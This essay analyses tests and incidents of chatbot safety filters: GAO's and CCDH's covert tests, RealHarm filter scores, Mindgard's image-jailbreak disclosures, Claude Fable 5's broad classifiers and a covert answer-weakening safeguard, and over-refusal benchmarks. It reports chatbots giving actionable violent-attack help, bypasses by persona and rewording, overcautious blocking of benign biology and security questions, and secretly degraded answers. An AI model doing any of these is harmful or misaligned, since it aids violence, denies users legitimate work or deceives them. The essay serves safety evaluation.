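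OpenAI questioned how much of the plans came from ChatGPT. The investigators had combined the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI argued that the report didn't consistently separate the three. GAO pointed to its methodology and replied that ChatGPT had ultimately supplied information that someone could use in an attack. Both statements can be true, but neither establishes how far someone without the investigators' background would have got.

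All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. To support this, OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or gave safer alternatives. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), OpenAI considered that three of the original responses fell short of its policies, and the newer model refused the requests behind all three.

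By OpenAI's standard, then, ChatGPT handled about 99% of the requests correctly, and GAO still got what it was looking for. Both can be true because if each request has a 1% chance of producing an unsafe answer, a person who sends 300 has a 95% chance of getting at least one. Some of the useful material may also have come from answers that OpenAI considers acceptable, because an attacker can combine harmless answers with information from elsewhere. According to Walsh's account in FedScoop, one company that GAO spoke with had sorted the results of more than 300 prompts into roughly equal thirds: harmless answers, refusals, and redirections towards something safer. Walsh saw this as almost a demonstration of the safeguards, though one that ultimately failed.

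The replay may make the newer model, GPT-6 Astra, look harder to get past than it is, because the investigators had no chance to adapt to its refusals. Xu and colleagues' fixed conversations have the same limitation. OpenAI ran the replay itself, and GAO's report contains no independent check of it.

SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said that it moderates accounts differently according to risk, and that it considers the paid US accounts GAO used less risky than free or foreign ones. GAO's result may therefore not apply to Grok's free users. But if paying customers do get looser moderation, an attacker could get it too by buying a subscription.

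Anthropic also asked GAO for more detail "so that we can reproduce the results" and perhaps strengthen the safeguards, according to a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. The testers whom Anthropic and OpenAI invite under government agreements already share their findings with the companies. A covert tester has to decide afterwards what to hand over, and until then the company may not know which of its millions of conversations to look at. One transcript could be enough to train a filter against that kind of bypass, as in the *Rapid Response* experiments. GAO could privately give a company the transcripts from its own chatbot.

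### Chatbots that helped without a bypass

In November and December 2025, researchers at CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, covertly tested ten chatbots without trying to bypass their safety filters. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the researchers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys and tested each chatbot on 18 scenarios, including school shootings and political assassinations. In each scenario, two messages suggested that the user had violence in mind, and two more asked for practical help. The researchers ran every scenario twice, making 72 requests for help per chatbot and 720 in all.

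The ten chatbots gave "actionable assistance" in about 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%. Eight helped more than half the time. Perplexity helped in every response and Meta AI in 97%. ChatGPT helped in 61%, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. Claude did best, refusing 49 of its 72 requests.

Snapchat's My AI also refused most requests, although Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* describes it as little more than a rebranded version of ChatGPT. If so, the difference between its refusals and ChatGPT's suggests that a company's own instructions and filters can matter as much as the underlying model, though the two products may have been running different versions of that model. Character.AI failed in another way when, in one response, its content filter notice appeared only after the chatbot had recommended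 weapons.

Gizmodo calls the study limited in scope and statistical rigour. With 72 responses per chatbot, drawn from only 18 scenarios, small differences between chatbots could be chance, but the gap between Claude and Perplexity is far too large for that. The average of 75% also counts a chatbot with few users as much as ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how often a typical user would get help.

It is harder to decide what counts as help, because some of the requests, such as one for a map of a school, would be harmless from most people and became alarming only because of the earlier messages. The test therefore mainly measured whether a chatbot connected a request with what the user had already said. A useful comparison would be to send each chatbot the same requests without the hostile opening. A chatbot that helped just as often with the opening as without it would be ignoring the context,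 while one that helped less often with it would be using the context, though not enough. OpenAI called the researchers' methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since updated its model. Google said the test had used an older version of Gemini, and Meta said it had fixed the problem.

GAO's investigators met refusals on every platform, including the three that CCDH and CNN had also tested. The models had changed between the tests, but the requests probably differed too. A filter can catch a direct request for help with a bomb without knowing anything else about the user, so the investigators needed a bypass. CCDH and CNN asked many questions that a filter could recognise as dangerous only by checking the earlier conversation. Blocking the techniques that GAO used would do little for a chatbot that misses such questions, because users can ask them without a bypass.

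### Collections of published incidents

Outsiders also learn about failures from users who publish them. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, has an entry, *Incident 420*, on the first weeks of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. According to the entry, users got past the chatbot's content and keyword filters "with relative ease", in some cases by having it adopt a persona. The entry links to 11 reports: a tweet, a post on the forum LessWrong, and nine news articles.

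One entry covers a very large number of bypasses, because the database groups incidents that share a cause, a harm and a system under the first one reported. The number of entries therefore can't be used to estimate how often a filter fails. An automatic system also labelled the AI as the main cause of this incident and the harm as unintentional, even though the entry describes people bypassing a filter on purpose. A count of deliberate attacks based on these labels would miss one of the best-known examples.

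In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether existing filters would have stopped real chatbot failures. The researchers, from the AI testing company Giskard, reviewed more than 700 incidents from the database, social media and news sites. They kept the 68 that had credible evidence and a published record of all or much of the conversation. They then rewrote the chatbot's side of each conversation to make a safe version, and ran ten moderation systems and three general language models on all 136 conversations.

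| System | Unsafe conversations caught (of 68) | Safe conversations wrongly flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 (10%) | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 (12%) | 0 |
| ShieldGemma | 24 (35%) | 12 (18%) |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 (43%) | 12 (18%) |
| Mistral Moderation | 29 (43%) | 19 (28%) |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 (49%) | 1 (1%) |
| Granite Guardian | 34 (50%) | 17 (25%) |
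| Lakera | 38 (56%) | 33 (49%) |
| LangchainEval | 47 (69%) | 8 (12%) |
| LLM Guard | 52 (76%) | 35 (51%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51 (75%) | 2 (3%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 (88%) | 3 (4%) |
| GPT-4o | 61 (90%) | 5 (7%) |

The percentages in the last column differ from the paper's because Le Jeune and colleagues define the false-positive rate as the share of a system's flags that were mistakes, which is 40% for LLM Guard. The last column uses the standard definition, the share of safe conversations that a system flagged. LLM Guard had the highest catch rate of the ten moderation systems, but it also flagged 51% of the safe conversations.

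Perspective and OpenAI's moderation tool were built to find abusive or dangerous content, and their scores are low mainly because most published failures are of other kinds. More than a third of the incidents involved false or invented information, and a filter can't detect a false claim about a company's refund policy without access to the policy. Other incidents involved a chatbot that embarrassed its owner or lost track of the conversation.

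The general language models did much better, but they had advantages in the test. They received the researchers' own list of hazards and processed each conversation as a whole, while most of the other systems processed one message or exchange at a time. GPT-4o had also drafted the safe replies that it later judged, although people edited them. Some of the incidents, including Tay's remarks about the Holocaust, were famous enough that they may have been in the models' training data.

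The scoring was lenient toward filters that read single messages. In the unsafe version of a conversation, a filter got credit for flagging a message from either the user or the chatbot, but in the safe version, only flags on the chatbot's messages counted as mistakes. So a filter that flagged a user's provocative question could get credit in the unsafe version without being penalized in the safe one.

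Half of the test conversations were unsafe, a far higher share than in normal traffic. In this test, 33 of the 34 flags from Azure's filter were correct. If one conversation in a thousand were unsafe and the filter's error rates stayed the same, only about 3% of its flags would be correct. That estimate is rough because it depends on a single false alarm, but the share of correct flags would certainly fall.

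### Why published cases are a biased sample

A conversation appears in a collection like RealHarm only if the safeguards failed and someone noticed the failure, kept a copy and wanted to publish it. The collection therefore contains a system's misses, much like those in BlenderBot 3's public records, and none of its successes. The misses that get published also depend on who saw them. A customer has good reason to post a screenshot of an absurd answer from a delivery company's chatbot, while a person who gets useful instructions for a weapon is better off keeping quiet.

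Le Jeune and colleagues looked only at incidents that had become public, which limits what their figures can show about causes. They attribute 76% of incidents to flaws in the model, 15% to deliberate abuse and 9% to technical faults. The share of deliberate abuse could be too low, because successful criminals don't publish their conversations, or too high, because people who trick a chatbot for fun often do. The finding that almost 90% of incidents harmed the company's reputation is close to circular for the same reason. The researchers acknowledge the bias and advise against using RealHarm as a quantitative benchmark.

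Other failures become public only after a disaster. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports on a lawsuit over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. The family of a wounded child alleges that ChatGPT gave the attacker information and guidance. OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the attacker for breaking its rules but had decided the violations didn't meet its threshold for informing the police. The attacker then opened a second account. Without the shooting, outsiders would probably never have heard of the ban or the second account, and they can't know how many similar bans ended without violence.

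### How outsiders' reports reach developers

In Le Jeune and colleagues' review of published incidents, 69% led to no operational change, 19% to a patch and 12% to the shutdown of the system. The 69% figure is probably too high, because some companies may have made changes without announcing them.

Mindgard, a British company that looks for weaknesses in AI systems, has reported at least two ways of getting forbidden images from ChatGPT. According to Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026), the company found one of them on 1 January, told OpenAI on 28 January and published on 19 February. OpenAI later said it had fixed what appears to be the same problem, but Mindgard produced a new example using another method.

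The BBC made the other case public in June 2026, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake … Images* describes it. Mindgard reported the failure in May and at first received an automated message. Its researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but small changes to the wording got round the block. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said it had investigated and added safeguards. The researchers found that further small changes still produced some of the forbidden material.

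That pattern would fit a repair aimed too closely at the reported wording, like the text patterns in *Rapid Response*, though OpenAI hasn't published how the repair worked. The timing suggests that OpenAI responded faster to a journalist's enquiry than to the original report, but it may already have been working on the problem. When a company fixes a reported failure promptly, the person who found it has less reason to go to the press, so the cases that become news probably make reporting look less effective than it is. Mindgard also has a commercial interest in publicity.

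Reporting a jailbreak to one company doesn't protect another company's users. In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that the technique Mindgard had used on ChatGPT also worked on Grok. SpaceXAI didn't respond to a request for comment.

Grok repeatedly refused the prompt when Axios tried it, but Mindgard said that persistence could eventually produce forbidden images. Both can be right, because a chatbot may respond differently each time to the same request. If a prompt works one time in ten, ten attempts will all fail about 35% of the time. A developer who tries a reported bypass a few times and gets only refusals could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the report was wrong or that a fix had worked.

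## When filters block harmless conversation

The quickest way to prevent bypasses is to block more requests. Anthropic did this on a large scale in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. The model uses the same network as Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts to vetted organisations because it is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 is open to the public, so Anthropic added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one).

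### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic tuned these classifiers cautiously and warned that they would catch some harmless requests. In biology and chemistry, it sent most requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, because it worried that well-resourced groups would seek help with dangerous research and that models could now do useful parts of it. In one test, Mythos-class models were better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapies use such shells to deliver treatments, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

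Anthropic said that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It also had a reason to block requests that were probably harmless, which is that many jailbreaks, by its account, get only slightly past a filter. With a wide safety margin around the dangerous requests, those jailbreaks let through only harmless ones.

Complaints began within a day. In *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force said the model rejected anything loosely related to security, even a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, also a security specialist, found that just asking for secure code got a user moved to Opus 4.8. He thought the filter was reacting to vocabulary, though AIChief's *Security researchers raise alarms over Anthropic Fable's guardrails* reports that he found this understandable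 so early on.

The filter handled biology questions worse. Silicon Canals reports that it flagged questions about mRNA vaccines, prions and basic cancer mechanisms. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the writer describes asking "What is protein?" and getting the weaker model, although the same question soon worked normally. A researcher at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling set off the filter by typing only "Hello" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

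Text that the software sent along with the greeting probably caused the block. Hyrax (2026), citing a user's report, explains that the names of connected tools and the wording of a program's standing instructions can trigger the classifier. If a laboratory's software sends a list of genomics tools with every message, the classifier could therefore block any of them, whatever the user typed.

The complaints resumed when Fable 5 returned on 1 July after its export-control suspension. According to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly*, users posted screenshots of flagged questions about caterpillars and mitochondria, and Derya Unutmaz, a medical researcher, couldn't get a list of open questions in cancer research. The notice they saw called the safeguards "intentionally broad right now". Like published jailbreaks, these screenshots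 are a biased sample, because few people post biology questions that got ordinary answers.

Programming performance also fell because Anthropic had added the classifier that blocks the technique Amazon's researchers had found. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the model's score on a software engineering test fell by roughly ten points, to 54.8%. Nearly all the loss came from tasks that required diagnosing faults in running software, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. On tasks that required connecting systems, it fell only from 61.3% to 59.3%. Mercor attributes the drop to the classifier but doesn't say how many tasks went to Opus 4.8. The pattern fits Anthropic's warning that the classifier would flag more debugging.

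### How much harmless work the filter stopped

Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a switch to Opus 4.8, but outside testers found much higher rates on their own material. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* collects results from two testing companies, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, and from Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents. An anonymous test of academic questions provides another figure.

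| Who measured it | What they counted | Share blocked or rerouted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sessions in ordinary use | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks from ten general tests | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| Anonymous test | Academic multiple-choice questions | 36% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

The first and last figures are compatible. If 4% of sessions involve biology and the filter interrupts all of them, along with 0.5% of the rest, the average is about 4.5%. A biologist would hardly be able to use the model, even though most people wouldn't notice the filter much. The judges in Xu and colleagues' 2020 comparison did not strongly object to filters that seldom interrupted them, but an average like this one does not show that some people are interrupted all the time.

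How much a block harms the user also depends on what happens next. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests. Outside developers who connected their programs to Fable 5 got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.2% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and at 55.6% when each refusal counted as a failure. Opus 4.8 therefore supplied correct answers to about 38% of the questions. Users with exam questions like these lost very little from rerouting, but a refusal could have stopped a program in the middle of its work.

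The anonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives the most detail about which subjects the filter blocked. It is undated, but it used Opus 4.8 for comparison, which suggests that it predates the August revision. The tester sent Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions. Fable 5's filter blocked 43 of the 120 questions, while Opus 4.8 answered them all.

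The filter blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, along with 11 on virology, nine on college chemistry and eight on college medicine. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. The filter blocked nothing in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. It also let through all 15 computer security questions, which seems to conflict with Vals AI's result. A likely explanation is that the filter targeted practical security tasks, while the exam tested concepts.

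The overall figure of 36% depends on the choice of subjects. It would have been 57% without the three subjects unrelated to science or computing. The tester expected the filter to block virology questions, which accounted for 11 of the 43 blocks. The other 32 came from biology, chemistry and medicine, where the filter blocked 71% of questions. The tester stresses that the filter blocked high-school biology more often than virology, but with only 15 questions in each subject, that difference could be due to chance. The tester also used the first 15 questions in each subject, not a random selection, and asked each one once. Anthropic has since changed the filter, so nobody can repeat the test on the same version.

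Opus 4.8's clean record shows that Anthropic was willing to let a weaker model answer these questions. It isn't evidence that Fable 5's classifier malfunctioned, because Anthropic had designed that classifier to catch most biology. Most of the over-blocking probably happened because the rules were so broad, since Anthropic's separate filter against weapons development had a similar design and refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

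### What the August revision changed

The narrower biology rules that Anthropic introduced on 7 August let Fable 5 interpret lab results, discuss symptoms and help with coursework. Healthcare professionals also got more help with clinical work. However, requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

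Anthropic's main figure, a fall of about 85% in biology fallbacks, can't show whether the new filter misses more dangerous requests, because it includes correct fallbacks as well as mistaken ones. Suppose the old filter rerouted 10,000 requests, 20 of them dangerous, and the new one reroutes 1,500. The fall is 85% whether the 1,500 include all 20 dangerous requests or none. To show that misses hadn't risen, Anthropic would have to run both versions on the same dangerous requests and publish how many each caught, but it has published no such comparison.

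Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. It also reports an 85% reduction for biology and medicine, which is probably the same reduction made in August. Joseph Perla, whose company directs customers' requests to different models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

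### Visible and hidden filters

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that deliberately weakened answers, without telling the user, when it detected a request about developing advanced language models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document.

The system could do this weakening by rewriting the user's prompt, changing the model's activations to steer its behaviour, or using a small set of additional trained weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Its terms already banned the use of Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that a technical barrier would hinder the people most willing to break that rule.

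Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work in this way. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging other people's. Some critics accepted the restriction and objected only to the secrecy. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep rivals from using the model for this purpose but made a serious mistake by hiding what it did.

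Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as they already did in cybersecurity and biology. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company apologised and explained why it had originally hidden the safeguards: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". The company argued that hidden safeguards could be narrower and so would affect fewer innocent users.

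An attacker who sees a block knows the attempt has failed and can change one detail at a time until something gets through. An attacker who receives a plausible but weakened answer may not realise there is a filter to get past. To make a visible filter equally hard to beat, the developer may have to block more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives after the change.

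But a hidden filter's mistakes harm users more. Someone who sees a notice can use another model or report the error, while someone who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may spend days looking for the fault in their own work. Users can't complain about false alarms they don't know about, so Anthropic would also have lost one of its main ways of finding them. The 0.03% figure (300 requests in a million) covers all affected traffic, so we can't tell from it how many of those requests were harmless.

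The safeguard might not have stayed secret either. A rival laboratory could have given Fable 5 problems that the laboratory had already solved and checked whether the answers were unusually poor. The safeguard was aimed at competitors, but a student would have had far more trouble noticing it.

### Tests of over-refusal

Researchers had been measuring excessive refusals for several years. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, contains 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. It also includes 200 similar but unsafe requests, because a chatbot that answered everything would get a perfect score on the harmless ones. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless requests with its standard instructions and 14% without them.

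OR-Bench, from 2024, used language models to turn toxic requests into about 80,000 harmless ones that still resembled the originals. It also includes 600 toxic requests as a check, and models that refused more of these generally refused more of the harmless ones too. About 1,000 of the harmless requests form a harder subset, chosen because several leading models had refused them. A model's refusal rate on that subset is useful for comparing it with other models but is a poor estimate of how often it refuses in ordinary use.

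Newer models still have trouble with requests of this kind, as in Kim and Kim's 2026 experiments with stock apologies. But both benchmarks mainly test for refusals triggered by alarming language. Fable 5's filter blocked questions about giraffes and mitochondria, which a good score on XSTest wouldn't have ruled out. Ordinary exams revealed the problem because they cover whole subjects, including the parts that nobody thinks of as sensitive.

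### Partial answers

In August 2025, OpenAI changed how it trained its models to handle risky requests. Earlier training had mostly taught them to decide whether to answer or refuse based on the request. This works badly when the same question could come from an engineer or an arsonist. The newer method, safe completions, trains models to judge whether the reply is safe, so they can give partial answers. When even a partial answer would be unsafe, they can decline and suggest a safer way to reach the same goal.

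OpenAI's paper on the method, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describes a reward that multiplies a reply's safety score by its helpfulness score. In an example invented here, full instructions for something dangerous score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so the reward is 0. A bare refusal scores 1 for safety but 0.1 for helpfulness, so its reward is 0.1. A safe general explanation scores 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, so its reward is 0.6 and training favours it. If the system scored only whether the model had refused, the explanation might count as a failure.

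OpenAI compared GPT-5, which had this training, with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. GPT-5 was safer on questions with both harmless and harmful uses, and more helpful overall. Its mistakes were usually less serious. The two models differ in other ways, but OpenAI also found these benefits in controlled experiments.

Partial answers have limits as a replacement for filters. The model has to judge how much detail is safe, and a jailbreak can distort that judgement. An attacker can also assemble a plan from several acceptable answers, as GAO's investigators did with material from the chatbots and elsewhere. A model also can't give a partial answer if a filter diverts the request first. Fable 5's classifiers screened each prompt before the model received it, and a question about mitochondria went to another model as a result.

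### Narrower rules, verification and appeals

Narrower rules, like those Anthropic introduced in August, help all users without requiring them to do anything. A developer can also relax the rules for less capable models. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 launched without rerouting biology questions, because Anthropic considered it less dangerous in that field than Fable 5. In cybersecurity, Anthropic let users scan source code for vulnerabilities with Opus 5 but rerouted requests to write exploits. This approach becomes harder to maintain as cheaper models improve, and Opus 5.5 reroutes some biology questions.

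With verification, a provider checks who the user is as well as what they write. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. The first, for defensive work such as analysing malicious software, is open to individuals who have a paid plan and show government identification. Only organisations can get the second level, which covers authorised attacks on computer systems. They need evidence such as professional certifications or a record of published work, and each can give access to at most 75 people. The third level covers tests of systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

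Anthropic aims to decide on first-level applications in two days and second-level applications in two weeks, though high demand was causing delays in October 2026. Rejected applicants can try again after seven days. Filters may still block work that approved users have permission to do. Anthropic offers life scientists a separate programme with looser biology filters.

Verification can give a professional far more freedom than any rule for the general public could. It helps people without an institution much less, such as a student on a free account or an independent researcher whose work involves attacking systems. It also makes approved accounts valuable to thieves, which is presumably why Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication and short-lived access keys. Participants must also normally let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse.

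People who aren't verified have fewer options. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* suggests that they send feedback, switch to an older model, or reword the message and explain its purpose. It also advises them to avoid encoded text, including the identifiers that version-control software gives to saved versions of code, because these can look like an attempt to disguise a request. Attackers also reword messages until they get through, so a provider that counts repeated blocks against a user could punish people who follow this advice.

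Formal appeals make sense when a company closes an account, because the user could get it back. Appeals are less useful for a single blocked message, since the user can usually ask another chatbot long before anyone reviews the case. Complaints about blocked messages are more useful as examples for retraining, provided the developer checks them first. Some come from people who were rightly refused, like the complaints that skewed Peng and colleagues' reward model.

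### When strictness is worth its cost

The argument for very strict filters rests on the difference between the harm from a miss and the cost of a false alarm. Let *p* be the probability that a request is dangerous, *M* the harm from answering a dangerous request, and *B* the cost of blocking a harmless one. On average, blocking does less harm than answering when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, or

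*p* > *B* / (*M* + *B*).

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, as it might be for an insult, the filter should block requests with more than about a 9% chance of being harmful. If a miss is a million times as bad, it should block anything with more than about a one-in-a-million chance. No classifier can reliably distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-ten-million risk, so a developer who believes the stakes are that high will end up blocking most requests on the subject.

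Anthropic's threat reports lend some support to this position. Common Dreams, citing NBC News, describes five cases of research on highly contagious diseases. In each, Anthropic suspected that the researchers had links to a government or military in a country it had banned, had hidden their location or identity, or both. Their requests could pass for ordinary science, so a filter that blocked only openly dangerous requests might have missed them. But Anthropic couldn't establish that any of the researchers meant harm, so these cases don't show that a strict filter prevented an attack.

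The formula also shows where the argument can go wrong. *M* is only a fraction of the harm of a biological attack, because one answer rarely decides whether an attack succeeds. If an answer would make the difference in one dangerous case in a thousand, *M* is a thousandth of that harm, or less if the person could get the same help elsewhere. Rerouting also reduces *B*, since most people lose little from a slightly weaker answer. But *B* could be large for a scientist who needs the stronger model to develop a treatment, and society also loses if the treatment arrives later.

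Anthropic made the same point about alternatives when it defended Fable 5 after the Amazon bypass. By that reasoning, blocking a task that weaker models do equally well adds little protection unless it keeps attackers from something more dangerous. Developers then have reason to relax older restrictions as other models catch up, while keeping the strictest filters for what only the newest model can do.
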